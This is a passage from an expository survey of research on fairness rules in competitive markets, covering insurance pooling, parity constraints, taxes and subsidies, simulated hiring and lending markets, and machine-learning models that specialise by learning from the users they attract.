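If the high-risk group has a 2.5% chance of a loss, both groups save money by sharing a pool at one price. If the chance is 4%, the low-risk group does better alone and leaves, so the high-risk group pays $57.53. Both groups would have paid less under proportional pricing, in which people pay their own expected losses plus a share of the margin that reflects how much uncertainty they add. Solidarity can therefore leave the high-risk group, which it is meant to help, paying more. Donahue and Barocas prove that if a pool's single price is lower than what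 the low-risk group would pay on its own, no combination of members would want to leave.

The largest subsidy gives all the savings from pooling to the high-risk group, while the low-risk group pays what it would pay alone. When the difference in risk is small, this subsidy makes high-risk people pay slightly less than low-risk people.

Proportional pricing keeps the pool together in both cases, but low-risk people benefit when the other group becomes riskier. When that group's risk rises from 2.5% to 4%, the low-risk price falls from $28.36 to $27.28 because the riskier group pays more of the margin. Donahue and Barocas also prove that in a pool like this, prices can't depend only on each person's own risk and still add up to exactly what the insurer needs. This is a problem for actuarial fairness, which usually holds that other people's risks shouldn't affect one's premium.

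The savings from pooling matter most when the low-risk group is small. If two equally large groups had risks of 2% and 2.5%, the formula implies that the low-risk group would leave a single-price pool once each group had more than about 790 members, because the safety margin in its own pool would then be small enough. With 100 low-risk and 5,000 high-risk people, the low-risk people would stay, because they would pay about $29 in the shared pool and $48 alone. Large insurers have far more customers than this, so smaller safety margins alone are unlikely to support much solidarity for common risks.

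The model also assumes that all insurers follow the same pricing rule and that low-risk people can keep others out of their pool. An insurer that had to accept everyone at $32.52 would attract high-risk people too, and the price would not last.

### Fair prices for French motor insurance

Boonen and colleagues tested fair pricing methods on two French datasets of private car insurance, one with 100,000 policies and the other with 17,001. They treated sex as the protected characteristic. The simplest method leaves sex out of the model. Another also removes the part of every other variable that sex predicts. A third predicts each person's claims as a man and as a woman, then averages the two, weighted by the shares of men and women. A fourth averages each person's past claims with an estimate of what they would have claimed as the other sex, then trains the model on the result.

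They used each method with a standard actuarial regression and with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. With XGBoost on the larger dataset, women's average predicted premium was 74% of men's when the model used sex and 89% when it did not. Removing the part of the other variables that sex predicts raised this to 95%, and the prediction error was about 1.5% higher than in the model that used sex.

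To check for adverse selection, Boonen and colleagues compared the more elaborate methods with the model that omits sex. They sorted customers by the ratio of the two prices and examined their actual claims. An insurer that adopted the fairer method would presumably attract customers whose price fell and lose those whose price rose. It would tend to attract people with low claims if it used the regression models, and people with high claims if it used XGBoost.

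Boonen and colleagues conclude that more accurate models may worsen adverse selection. Another possible explanation is that the rival's accuracy matters more than the fair insurer's. If a rival predicts claims well, the people it charges more than the fair insurer does will usually cost more to insure. The test also doesn't model competition, so it can't show how many customers would move or how rivals would respond. Low claims don't guarantee a profit either, since an insurer loses money on a customer who claims 60 and pays 55.

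*Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (Huang and Shimao, 2026) adds customers' demand and the insurer's choice of price to this kind of analysis. It also uses two French car insurance datasets, with gender as the protected characteristic. Its framework covers both fairness criteria and bans on price optimisation, in which an insurer sets prices partly by how customers are likely to react. Boonen and colleagues report that Maryland banned the practice in 2014 and seventeen other states followed.

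The two kinds of rule interact because equal prices can include unequal markups. In a talk summarised by the Actuaries Institute, Fei Huang points out that insurers can charge a higher markup to a lower-risk group that is less likely to shop around. In the opening example, an insurer could charge both groups 105 and earn 5 on each high-cost customer but 45 on each low-cost one. Customers' reluctance to switch helps to sustain a shared price, but it can also let an insurer keep the extra money as profit.

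### When parity for each buyer backfires

Some fairness rules apply to how much each firm buys or sells rather than to its prices. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) studies such rules in markets where buyers with limited budgets compete for scarce items, such as advertising space.

One of their examples has three advertisers, each with a budget of 1, and two pages, which we can think of as Anna's and Ben's. An employer values all the space on Anna's page at 0.4 and all the space on Ben's at 1.5. Of the other two advertisers, one values Anna's page at 5 and the other values Ben's at 5. In equilibrium, the price of Ben's page is 1.5, and the employer buys a third of it and none of Anna's.

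Suppose a rule requires the employer to buy equal amounts of both pages. Even if the employer buys nothing, competition between the other two advertisers keeps each page at a price of 1. The two pages together cost 2 but are worth only 1.9 to the employer, so it stops advertising. Ben no longer sees job advertisements, and Anna still sees none. The advertiser that competed for Ben's page gets all of it at a lower price.

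Anna can also lose under the rule. Suppose a second employer values her page at 1.1 and Ben's at 0.4. Without the rule, it would buy about 9% of Anna's page. Under the rule, the pair of pages is worth only 1.5 to it, so it stops advertising as well. The two employers partly balanced each other, but a rule applied to each buyer separately doesn't account for this.

Peysakhovich and colleagues looked for this effect in 100 random markets with 8 buyers and 10 items, and the total exposure of the disadvantaged items never fell. This is only weak reassurance, because the example depends on a buyer that barely finds the market worthwhile. They drew all the buyers' valuations from the same range, so almost every buyer spent its full budget.

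### Taxes and subsidies

A regulator can also change the prices that buyers face. Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that suitable taxes and subsidies can make a market meet any achievable target that is a weighted sum of purchases. The tax on buyer $i$ for item $j$ is

$$t_{ij} = \sum_k A_{kij}\,\lambda_k$$

where $A_{kij}$ is the weight of that purchase in target $k$, and $\lambda_k$ measures how costly the target is to meet. A negative tax is a subsidy.

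Suppose the regulator wants the first employer to have at least a third of Anna's page. The other advertiser for that page would spend its budget of 1 on the remaining two thirds, so the whole page would cost 1.5. The page is worth only 0.4 to the employer, so the regulator has to pay a subsidy of 1.1 per page, or about 0.37 for a third. The employer then appears equally often on both pages, which the parity rule did not achieve.

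The minimum for Anna's page works because money from outside covers the employer's loss. A regulator could also enforce the parity rule by taxing the employer's purchases of Ben's page and subsidising its purchases of Anna's by the same amount, but the pair would still cost 2 and the employer would still leave.

The same reasoning applies to insurance. If insurers pay a tax of 20 for each low-cost customer and receive a subsidy of 20 for each high-cost one, competition leads to a price of 80 for both groups, even if no rule requires equal prices. But if cover is worth only 70 to the low-cost group, the tax can't exceed 10, which gives the prices of 70 and 90 in the last row of the first table. A larger subsidy for the high-cost group would have to come from general taxation.

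The regulator can set taxes without knowing what each buyer is willing to pay. It can start with no taxes, measure how far the market is from the target, adjust the taxes in proportion, and repeat. Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that this leads to the right taxes if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate and buyers' preferences stay the same. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* reports that a learned tax policy raised welfare by about 11% in a simulated health insurance market.

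Subsidies can also hurt some of the people who qualify for them. In another of Peysakhovich and colleagues' examples, two buyers receive a subsidy for one item, but one of them prefers a different item. The subsidy pushes buyers who don't receive it towards that item, which raises its price and lowers this buyer's welfare from 1.12 to 1. In their random markets, minimum targets mostly helped the intended buyers but made others worse off, while parity rules helped some buyers and hurt others in each group.

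### Personal prices from a single seller

Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, consider a monopolist that knows exactly what each customer would pay. Without any rule, the seller charges each person that amount, so nobody gains from buying. They then require the seller to offer both groups the same range of prices among people who cost the same to serve. A stricter rule also requires equal shares of each group to buy at each price.

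The example below shows how the stricter rule can hurt the group that values the product less. Two people in that group value it at 1 and 6, two people in the other group value it at 5 and 10, and serving all four costs nothing.

| | Prices offered to low-value group | Prices offered to high-value group | Profit | Gain, low-value group | Gain, high-value group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 and 6 | 5 and 10 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
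| Same range of prices | 10 and 5 | 5 and 10 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Same outcomes | 1 and 6 | 1 and 6 | 14 | 0 | 8 |

Under the first rule, the seller offers a price of 10 to the person who would pay only 1. This person doesn't buy, but the offer lets the seller charge someone in the other group 10. The person who values the product at 6 pays 5 and gains 1. The stricter rule prevents the seller from using a refused offer this way because it requires equal shares of both groups to buy. The seller then profits most by setting prices at what the low-value group will pay, so all the buyers' gains go to the high-value group.

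Strack and Yang prove that, in their model, the stricter rule never makes the low-value group better off and usually makes it worse off. If that group values the product less because it is poorer, the rule helps the richer group at the poorer group's expense. The low-value group could instead be the more advantaged one, for example if its members have better alternatives.

Even the milder rule may do little for the people it aims to protect. A group gains less as it becomes a larger share of the customers, because the seller then tailors its prices more closely to that group. Several pricing schemes can also earn the same maximum profit, and some of them leave the low-value group with no gain.

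Other results for a single seller also depend on details. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) shows that a seller can sometimes equalise its prediction errors for two groups in two ways, one that helps consumers and one that harms them.

### What rivals might change

A seller with rivals can't charge people everything the product is worth to them. Suppose any insurer can provide cover at a cost of 60, and a customer would pay up to 15 extra to stay with their current insurer. If a rival can make this customer a personal offer, it will go as low as 60, so the current insurer can charge at most 75, even if the cover is worth 200 to the customer. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Algorithmic Pricing and Regulation* (2026) argues that detailed customer data let a monopolist take more from its customers but can intensify competition between rivals. Strack and Yang cite a two-firm model in which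 consumers can be better off with personal prices than with a uniform price.

A fairness rule could therefore weaken competition by making personal offers more expensive. An insurer that cut its price for a customer who was about to leave might have to offer a similar cut to someone in the other group who would have stayed anyway. But rivals could also help people whom a single seller would exclude. The person in the example who is offered a price of 10 for something they value at 1 might get a better offer elsewhere. Strack and Yang's results don't show which effect would be larger.

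If the products were identical and switching were free, competition would push every price down to cost. People who cost the same would then pay the same, whatever their group, so Strack and Yang's milder rule would hold without enforcement. Unlike solidarity, that rule lets prices follow costs, so a rival can't break it by offering the low-cost group a cheaper policy. But it doesn't reduce the gap between the group that pays 100 and the group that pays 60.

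## Simulated markets in which firms follow different policies

Fairness policies are often voluntary, so some firms in a market adopt them and others don't. For example, when some firms voluntarily charge a shared price, rivals that ignore it can take the customers who cost them less to serve. Researchers have used simulations to study such mixed markets.

### Fifty employers and two hiring policies

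Dai and colleagues ask whether a policy that 40% of employers adopt brings 40% of the benefit of universal adoption. Their simulated job market has 50 employers that each hire 10 people per round. Each round, 1,250 new applicants join those still looking for work, and anyone without a job after ten rounds gives up. About 40% of applicants therefore eventually find a job.

Each applicant belongs to group A or group B and has a score. Scores average 0 in group A and −0.3 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Dai and colleagues take no position on whether the difference comes from skill or from a biased assessment. Group B makes up either 25% or 50% of new applicants.

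Non-compliant employers hire the ten applicants with the highest scores. In any one simulation, compliant employers either all follow local parity, based on their own applicants, or all follow global parity, based on everyone looking for work. An employer that added 0.3 to every score in group B would get the same results as one that followed local parity.

Applicants apply to one employer per round. They choose in one of three ways:

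- at random;
- with a fixed preference, so that group B leans slightly towards compliant employers and group A towards the others;
- by learning, so that each group compares its acceptance rates at the two kinds of employer after every round and shifts a little towards the better one.

With learning, the market settles when a group has the same chance at both kinds of employer, or when it applies to only one kind.

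Dai and colleagues measure progress by group B's impact ratio across the whole market. A ratio of about 0.75, the value when no employer complies, counts as no progress, and a ratio of 1 is parity. They ran ten simulations for each number of compliant employers from 0 to 50.

### Random choice and fixed preferences

When applicants choose employers at random, compliance by 40% of employers brings 40% of the benefit of full compliance. Every employer sees the same mix of people, so one employer's policy doesn't affect another's applicants.

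A slight preference is enough to change this. Suppose half of employers comply, and 55% of group B and 45% of group A apply to them. The table shows a simplified calculation in which each person applies once.

| Group B's share of applicants | Policy | Group B's share of non-compliant employers' hires | Group B's share of compliant employers' hires | Progress towards parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
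| 25% | Global | 17% | 25% | 19% |
| 25% | Local | 17% | 29% | 56% |
| 50% | Global | 38% | 50% | 14% |
| 50% | Local | 38% | 55% | 47% |

Non-compliant employers hire fewer people from group B than before, because fewer apply to them. Compliant employers can't make up for this under global parity, since their quota stays the same, but under local parity their quota rises with the number of applicants from group B. The simulations show the same pattern, with progress less than proportional in three of the four cases and more than proportional under local parity with a 25% minority.

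### Learning applicants and global parity

The results are more extreme when applicants learn. Under global parity, if group B is 25% of the population, the first 80% of employers to comply produce about half of the possible gain, and the last 20% produce the rest. If group B is half of the population, the first 80% produce no gain.

In the case with equal groups, group B gets about 214 of the 500 jobs in each round when there is no policy. Rejected applicants keep applying, so group B makes up about 54% of the people looking for work, and a compliant employer gives group B 54% of its jobs. If 20 employers comply, they hire 108 people from group B. The other 30 employers would hire about 128 if applications were spread evenly, for a total of 236.

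But people in group B notice that compliant employers accept them more often and start applying there, while group A moves the other way. This continues until each group's chance of being hired is the same at both kinds of employer. The non-compliant employers then hire only 106 people from group B, and the total is back to 214.

The total must return to 214 as long as both groups apply to both kinds of employer. Non-compliant employers use one cutoff for everyone, so group B does worse there by the usual margin. Each group has the same chances at compliant employers as at non-compliant ones, so group B does worse by that margin at compliant employers too.

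Additional compliant employers add jobs for group B only once the group has stopped applying to non-compliant employers altogether. This requires compliant employers to offer group B at least 214 jobs. Forty compliant employers, or 80% of all employers, offer 216.

A 25% minority reaches this point sooner, at around 35 compliant employers, because it gets about 99 jobs without any policy and makes up about 28% of applicants. By this calculation, it would be about a third of the way to parity when 40 employers comply. Dai and colleagues found that it was halfway, so the calculation is only approximate for the smaller group.

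### Local parity and segregation

Under local parity, the change is sudden and comes much earlier. With a 25% minority and applicants who learn, compliance by the first 20% of employers has practically no effect, but the market reaches full parity when about 30% comply. With equal groups, the jump comes when 40% to 50% of employers comply.

A compliant employer now accepts both groups at the same rate, while a non-compliant one accepts group A at a higher rate than group B. If only a few employers comply, group B applies to them in greater numbers until its chances there are no better than elsewhere. Group A then has better chances at non-compliant employers, so it stops applying to compliant ones. The compliant employers give every job to group B because no one else applies. The table shows the case of a 25% minority, for which parity means 125 jobs.

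| Compliant employers | Hired from group A by compliant employers | Hired from group B by compliant employers | Hired from group B by other employers | Total hired from group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 99 | 99 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 12 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 15 | 25 | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| 25 | 125 | 125 | 0 | 125 |

The first ten employers to comply mostly hire people from group B who would have found a job anyway. The next few add jobs for the group, and the groups reach parity once 12 or 13 employers comply. By the same calculation, the change starts at 43% compliance for equal groups, which reach parity at 50%.

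In the row with 15 compliant employers, the market satisfies demographic parity perfectly, although 35 of the 50 employers hire nobody from group B. In the simulations, those 35 receive no applications from the group. Workers in Becker's model also moved towards the employers who treated them best, but in response to prejudice rather than to a fairness policy that only some employers follow. Global parity produces similar segregation once group B has left the non-compliant employers.

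Dai and colleagues point out that this outcome conflicts with two common arguments for affirmative action, that it makes workplaces more diverse and that it brings groups together. A supporter who mainly wants group B to get its share of jobs may still prefer local parity, because it achieves this with far fewer compliant employers.

### A misleading audit

Dai and colleagues describe compliant and non-compliant employers under global parity with learning applicants as ["indistinguishable"] by the test an auditor would naturally use, which compares the share of each group's applicants that an employer hires. The table applies the earlier calculation to 20 compliant employers and a 25% minority.

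| | 20 compliant employers | 30 other employers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 2,070 | 3,690 |
| Applicants from group B | 1,270 | 970 |
| Hired from group A | 144 | 257 |
| Hired from group B | 56 | 43 |
| Share of group A's applicants hired | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Share of group B's applicants hired | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Group B's share of new employees | 28% | 14% |

Both kinds of employer have an impact ratio of 0.63 and would fail the four-fifths test. Group B makes up twice as large a share of new hires at the compliant employers as at the others, but the compliant employers also attract many more applicants from the group.

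The hiring rates match because the policy no longer affects whom the compliant employers choose. Enough people from group B apply to them that hiring by score alone would fill the quota. An auditor who checked individual decisions would therefore also find no sign of the policy. Dai and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the policy itself as well as its results, and they suggest that compliant employers may want to disclose their policies to distinguish themselves.

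Under local parity, compliant employers pass the test, but the impact ratio cannot be calculated for a non-compliant employer with no applicants from group B. That employer might look as though it never had the chance to discriminate.

### Several applications at once

Real applicants can apply to many employers at once. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications from 3 million people to employers that used the same vendor's screening algorithms. Some of these people had applied for ten positions.

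Suppose everyone in the simulated market applied to all 50 employers and chose at random among their offers. With equal groups and half of the employers complying, group B would get about 226 jobs in a single round of hiring, compared with 214 without the policy and 250 at parity. That is about 30% of the way to parity, measured by the ratio of hiring rates. Progress would still be less than proportional to the share of employers complying, because compliant employers would hire many people from group B whom other employers would have hired anyway. With single applications, however, there was no progress at all.

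If every employer had the same applicants, the segregation would mostly disappear. Local and global parity would be the same policy, and group B would still get about 41% of the jobs at non-compliant employers. The sudden jump to parity under local parity therefore depends on people having to choose where to apply.

Multiple applications also put compliant employers at a disadvantage. In this example, about 24 of the 125 people they hire from group B have scores that every non-compliant employer would reject. *Test-Optional Admissions* (2023) describes the same problem for a college that stops requiring test scores while its competitors still require them. Among the applicants who withhold their scores, the weaker ones are less likely to get in elsewhere, so they are more likely to enrol. An employer in this position might drop its policy, but the employers in the simulation can't.

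### How applicants search

The simulated applicants choose employers based on how often each kind accepts people from their group, without considering their own scores. But someone in group B with a very high score has no reason to avoid non-compliant employers, which would hire them. If applicants considered their own scores, those employers would probably keep some strong employees from group B, so complete segregation seems unlikely.

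People may also respond to discrimination by applying more widely. *African Americans respond to labor market discrimination by searching more widely* (Pager and Pedulla, 2015) found that Black job seekers in the United States search more broadly, which works against segregation but may lower their wages and make their careers less coherent. If group B also searched more broadly in the simulation, fewer of its members would move to compliant employers, and the results would be closer to those for random choice.

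### Adding wages

All jobs in the simulation are equally good, so employers can't compete by paying more. If they could, a non-compliant employer could raise its pay to attract group B, which would weaken the sorting. Two models that include wages suggest that sorting and inequality can persist anyway.

In *Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers* (Lang, Manove and Dickens, 2012), firms advertise wages before workers decide where to apply. Mild prejudice or a small difference in productivity can then produce a large wage gap between Black and white workers. A gap in scores like the one in the simulation could therefore appear as a difference in pay as well as in hiring.

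The second, *Equal Pay for Similar Work* (Gentile Passaro, Kojima and Pakzad-Hurson, 2023), shows that laws requiring a firm to pay men and women the same for similar work can cause segregation even when every firm has to follow them. In the paper's basic model, a firm that employs both men and women has to pay everyone the same wage, however productive they are, but a firm that employs only men or only women can pay each person differently. One firm therefore hires all the men and the other hires all the women, and neither wants to poach from the other.

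The rule also shifts pay towards the larger group. Suppose there are 200 men and 100 women. The two firms must earn the same total profit in equilibrium, so the men's firm makes half as much per worker. If it makes $1 an hour from each man, the other firm makes $2 from each woman, so women's average pay is $1 further below what they produce than men's is. Gentile Passaro and colleagues also found more segregation in Chile after the country introduced such a law. The share of firms with employees of only one sex rose by 4.4 percentage points, from 34.3%.

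### Other scores and other criteria

Every employer in Dai and colleagues' model sees the same score, so they all agree on who the best applicants are. Real employers disagree more, although their rejections overlap. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would explain. If employers in the model assessed applicants differently, someone rejected by one employer could have a better chance at the next. The tipping points at 20% or 80% compliance would probably change, but people would still have a reason to move towards employers that accept them more often.

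The choice of criterion matters more. If the scores measure skill accurately, non-compliant employers already satisfy equal opportunity, so that criterion would require no change. If the scores understate group B's skill by 0.3, an employer that corrects the scores behaves like one with local parity, so the results for local parity apply.

Progress under global parity is less than proportional with fixed preferences, with learning, and with multiple applications, which makes this the most robust of these results. However, it depends on the number of jobs being fixed, and lenders don't face that limit. If only one of 20 lenders lowered its cutoff for group B and everyone in the group could apply there, the whole group would benefit. But that lender would receive all the borrowers the other 19 considered too risky.

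### Fair colleges and a shrinking pool

Uncoordinated policies can cause problems even if every institution tries to be fair. In *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024) study colleges that choose from the same applicants and have a target for the share of their students who come from a minority group. All applicants prefer the same college, so it chooses first. Each college balances its students' scores against its distance from its target.

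Admissions then affect who applies next. In the simplest version, more minority students apply if the minority's share of admissions is higher than its share of applicants. Let $s_t$ be the minority's share of applicants in round $t$, $\pi_t$ its share of admissions, and $\theta_{t+1}$ its expected share of applicants in the next round. Then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,(\pi_t - s_t)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of the response. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, Puranik and colleagues prove that the minority's share of applicants and of admissions eventually reaches the target, provided the speed declines suitably over time.

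In a second version, only the top students at each college inspire others to apply, which can reverse the result. In an invented example, 100 of 400 applicants belong to the minority, both groups have the same distribution of scores, and each of three colleges gives exactly 40% of its places to the minority.

| | Places | Minority students admitted | Minority students in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
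| First college | 40 | 16 | 5 of 20 |
| Second college | 20 | 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Third college | 80 | 32 | 1 of 40 |

The first college takes the 16 best minority students. The best minority students still available to the second college rank lower in their group than the majority students it admits, so none are in its top half. Across all the colleges, 6 of the 70 top students belong to the minority, about 9%, compared with 25% of applicants. As a result, fewer minority students apply next time, even though every college met its target.

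A single college with all 140 places would have about 18 minority students (25%) in its top 70, and the pool would stay the same. The decline therefore comes from the colleges choosing one after another. In simulations with three colleges of these sizes, Puranik and colleagues found that the minority's share of applicants fell substantially over time. A central coordinator choosing all the admissions together could end up close to the target, though some early decisions looked undesirable.

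In the model, scores at admission determine who will be a role model, but support during college may matter more. Puranik and colleagues suggest that colleges could avoid the decline by helping more of their students succeed. They acknowledge that no data yet show which version of the feedback is realistic. Competing colleges that coordinated admissions might face accusations of collusion.

### Lenders with different cutoffs and accuracy

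In *Systemic Fairness*, Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad simulate lenders that differ in how strict they are and how accurately they judge borrowers. Half of the 1,000 people in the simulation belong to a protected group that starts with lower chances of repayment. In each of 50 periods, 100 people apply for loans. Repaying a loan raises a person's chance of repaying the next one by 5 percentage points, and defaulting lowers it by the same amount. They measure unfairness by the gap in equal opportunity, for each lender and for the market as a whole.

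A stricter lender had a larger gap between the protected group and other borrowers, though competition from a second lender narrowed it. Greater accuracy didn't always narrow the gap. When both lenders required an 80% chance of repayment, the gap was largest if they judged everyone accurately. A lender with that requirement will always refuse a borrower it knows has a 75% chance of repaying, but a lender that makes mistakes will sometimes approve the loan. The protected group has fewer people above 80%, so it benefits more from such mistakes.

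Ray and colleagues also let lenders apply different cutoffs to the two groups. The gap grew when one lender was stricter with the protected group, and grew further when both were. It shrank when each lender was stricter with a different group. In this simulation, the unfair lenders offset each other, as in Gradwohl and colleagues' model.

A larger simulation with 20 lenders and 100,000 people shows the effect of unequal access. When everyone applied to every lender, most good borrowers in both groups got a loan. When people in the protected group applied to only three lenders at random, fewer of them got loans and the gap between the groups widened. The gap narrowed again when they chose their three from the ten most lenient lenders, but some of this gain disappeared if those lenders charged more and caused extra defaults.

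Ray and colleagues conclude that applying to as many lenders as possible improves fairness, and suggest that policymakers remove the costs of applying. But their main measures leave out loans to people who will default. Suppose each lender independently approves 20% of such people. One who applies to three lenders then has a 49% chance of getting a loan, and one who applies to all 20 has a 99% chance. The recommendation would help people who will repay, but it could also lead to many more defaults.

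### A learned tax on unfair firms

The simulations so far take firms' policies as given. MarketSim, the simulator in *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, lets firms choose their prices and lets a regulator tax them according to how fair they are. It models a health insurance market with two insurers and a credit market with five lenders. Each market has 200 high-income, 520 middle-income and 280 low-income customers. The customers differ in how much they cost to serve and how strongly they react to prices.

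A firm is fair in this model if it serves the same share of each income group. The market is fair if each group has the same opt-out rate, the share of people who buy from nobody. The regulator can observe each firm, which gives it some control over the market. The paper proves that if no firm's shares differ by more than $\epsilon$, the opt-out rates of any two groups differ by at most $n\epsilon$, where $n$ is the number of firms. With five lenders and a limit of 4 percentage points each, opt-out rates can't differ by more than 20 points.

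This does not contradict Gradwohl and colleagues' result that lenders can be fair individually and unfair together, because each customer in MarketSim buys from at most one firm. The firms' shares therefore add up to the share of the group that buys, and no overlap between firms can create a gap.

The regulator divides fairness into 20 brackets and sets a tax rate on profits for each. In the simple version, the rate falls steadily as fairness rises. In the learned version, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the rates to maximise what the paper calls social welfare, with a penalty for moving too far from the simple tax. The table compares both taxes with free competition and with a cartel, and shows profits relative to the cartel's.

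| | Profit after tax | Fairness | "Welfare" | Opt-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, free competition | 0.697 | 0.821 | 0.572 | 13.7% |
| Insurance, simple tax | 0.642 | 0.895 | 0.575 | 12.0% |
| Insurance, learned tax | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.633 | 12.1% |
| Insurance, cartel | 1.000 | 0.851 | 0.851 | 33.5% |
| Credit, free competition | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.416 | 17.3% |
| Credit, simple tax | 0.551 | 0.712 | 0.392 | 15.9% |
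| Credit, learned tax | 0.622 | 0.767 | 0.477 | 21.8% |
| Credit, cartel | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.709 | 39.5% |

As the paper reports, the learned tax raised welfare by about 11% in insurance and 15% in credit compared with free competition. But the paper defines welfare as the firms' average after-tax profit multiplied by the market's fairness. It leaves out what customers gain from buying, and it counts tax payments as a loss even though the government could spend the money. The cartel scores highest on this measure in both markets, although it leaves about a third of people without insurance and two fifths without credit.

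In insurance, the learned tax was no fairer than the simple one and left about as many people without cover, so its advantage was almost entirely higher profits. The paper suggests that the tax helped firms coordinate without explicit collusion. In credit, the learned tax made the market fairer, but the share of people without credit rose from 17.3% to 21.8%.

The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests measuring consumer surplus, the benefit that customers get beyond what they pay. In its model of how customers choose, the usual formula for group $i$ can be written as

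$$\text{CS}_i = \frac{\alpha_0 - \ln p_i}{\beta_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the group's opt-out rate, $\beta_i$ is its sensitivity to prices, and $\alpha_0$ is the value of not buying. A group is therefore worse off whenever its opt-out rate rises. Under the learned tax, the rate fell for people with low incomes and rose for those with middle and high incomes, in both markets. By this measure, the tax made 280 of the 1,000 customers better off and 720 worse off. A regulator might accept that trade to help the poorest group, but the reported welfare gain doesn't show whether it is worthwhile. *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* instead measures the effects on both consumers and firms, and finds that rules requiring equal prices widen the differences in markups.

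## Experiments with competing models that learn from the users they attract

Most of the simulated firms described so far judged people with scores that didn't depend on who their customers were, but many real services keep retraining their models on data from their own users.

### How users and models shape each other

When services compete, the retraining feedback loop starts with people choosing the service that works best for them. Each service retrains on its users' data, which makes its model better for people like them and often worse for everyone else. The next people to join then resemble the existing users, and the cycle repeats.

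Suppose two map apps estimate how long it takes to walk a kilometre. The 100 people in group A need 10 minutes and the 100 people in group B need 20. Each app gives everyone the same estimate, the average time of its own users. App 1 starts with 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, and app 2 starts with the reverse. After each round of retraining, half the people who would get a better estimate from the other app switch to it.

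| Round | App 1's users (A / B) | App 1's estimate | App 2's estimate | Squared error, each app's own users | Squared error, all 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 14 | 16 | 24 | 26 |
| 2 | 80 / 20 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| 3 | 90 / 10 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 41 |

A small initial difference has nearly separated the groups by the third round, although neither app was designed to specialise. The last two columns show that people get better estimates from the app they use, while each app becomes worse at estimating for the population as a whole. Researchers who study this loop reach different conclusions partly because some measure accuracy for each app's own users and others measure it for the whole population.

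### Unplanned specialisation

In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the loop with real learning algorithms. Each model started with a small random sample, which was only three people in two of the datasets. Users then arrived one at a time and each picked a model, and only that model received the user's data. Users had some idea of which models were right about them, so a correct model was $e^{\alpha}$ times as likely to be picked as an incorrect one. At $\alpha = 0$ users choose at random, at $\alpha = 2$ a correct model is about seven times as likely to be picked, and at $\alpha = 8$ it is about 3,000 times as likely.

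The data covered hand postures, incomes from the US census and pictures of clothing. With four neural networks, five postures and $\alpha = 8$, each network became good at recognising one or two postures and poor at the rest. With eight networks and the income data, one network specialised in men and another in women.

To isolate the effect of competition, Ginart and colleagues repeated the simulations but gave each winning model a random person's data instead of the data of the user it had won. Models that learned from the users they won were less accurate on the general population than these baseline models, and the gap grew as users became better informed. The same thing happened in a simulated recommendation market where users came back repeatedly and remembered how well each service had treated them.

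Users often got the most accurate predictions with an intermediate number of competing models. The total amount of data was fixed, so each additional model gave users another option but left every model with less data to learn from. In one test on hand postures, users did best with 16 models.

The table shows why an intermediate number of models can be best. It uses accuracy figures from an example in the paper and assumes the models make mistakes independently. A single model with all the data is right 90% of the time, two models that divide the data are each right 85% of the time, and models with almost no data are right 55% of the time.

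| How users choose | One model | Two models | Very many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 90% | 85% | 55% |
| Correct model four times as likely to win | 90% | 93% | 83% |
| Always a correct model if there is one | 90% | 98% | 100% |

Users who can't judge predictions do best with a single model, those who judge them perfectly do best with as many models as possible, and only moderately informed users do best with a number in between. The figure of 16 comes from one algorithm and 2,000 users, so it is weak evidence of how many firms a real market should have.

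It is less clear whether a larger initial sample would prevent specialisation. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *When Algorithms Compete, Who Wins?* (2020), James Zou, one of the researchers, said the effects appear however much data a firm has. In the paper's theorems, the effect of more initial data depends on the setting. For one simple algorithm, the guaranteed increase in error from competition shrinks quickly as the initial sample grows, and the paper suggests that enough initial data may be an effective countermeasure. But for linear regression with perfectly informed users, four competing models can have an average error on the general population at least 1.6 times that of a single model, whatever the size of the initial sample.

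Stanford HAI also applies the results to a bank that learns mostly from white, middle-aged customers and so overlooks young Hispanic applicants who would repay. Such a bank could well exist, but the rule for how users choose fits lending poorly because it assumes that they want accurate predictions, as someone looking for music or directions does. A borrower wants a loan, and one who is going to default is better off, at least at first, with a lender that wrongly predicts repayment. The other experiments and models below also assume that people look for accuracy or good recommendations, so they describe online services better than credit or hiring.

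### When rivals buy data

A firm can also pay for data about people it serves badly. Some American car insurers, for example, offer cheaper cover to drivers who let them monitor how they drive. *Competition over data* (Kwon, Ginart and Zou, 2022) added such purchases to the earlier experiment, with 18 competing models, seven datasets and 10,000 users. Each model could buy data from up to 400 users, and tried to when its prediction was uncertain. A user who received an offer accepted it, even if another model would have been more accurate.

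Buying data improved the models on average but usually made users worse off. In one test on hand-posture data, the models' average accuracy rose from 40.5% without purchases to 46.4% with the largest budget. In one test on insurance data, the accuracy of the predictions users chose fell from 87.5% to 81.4%.

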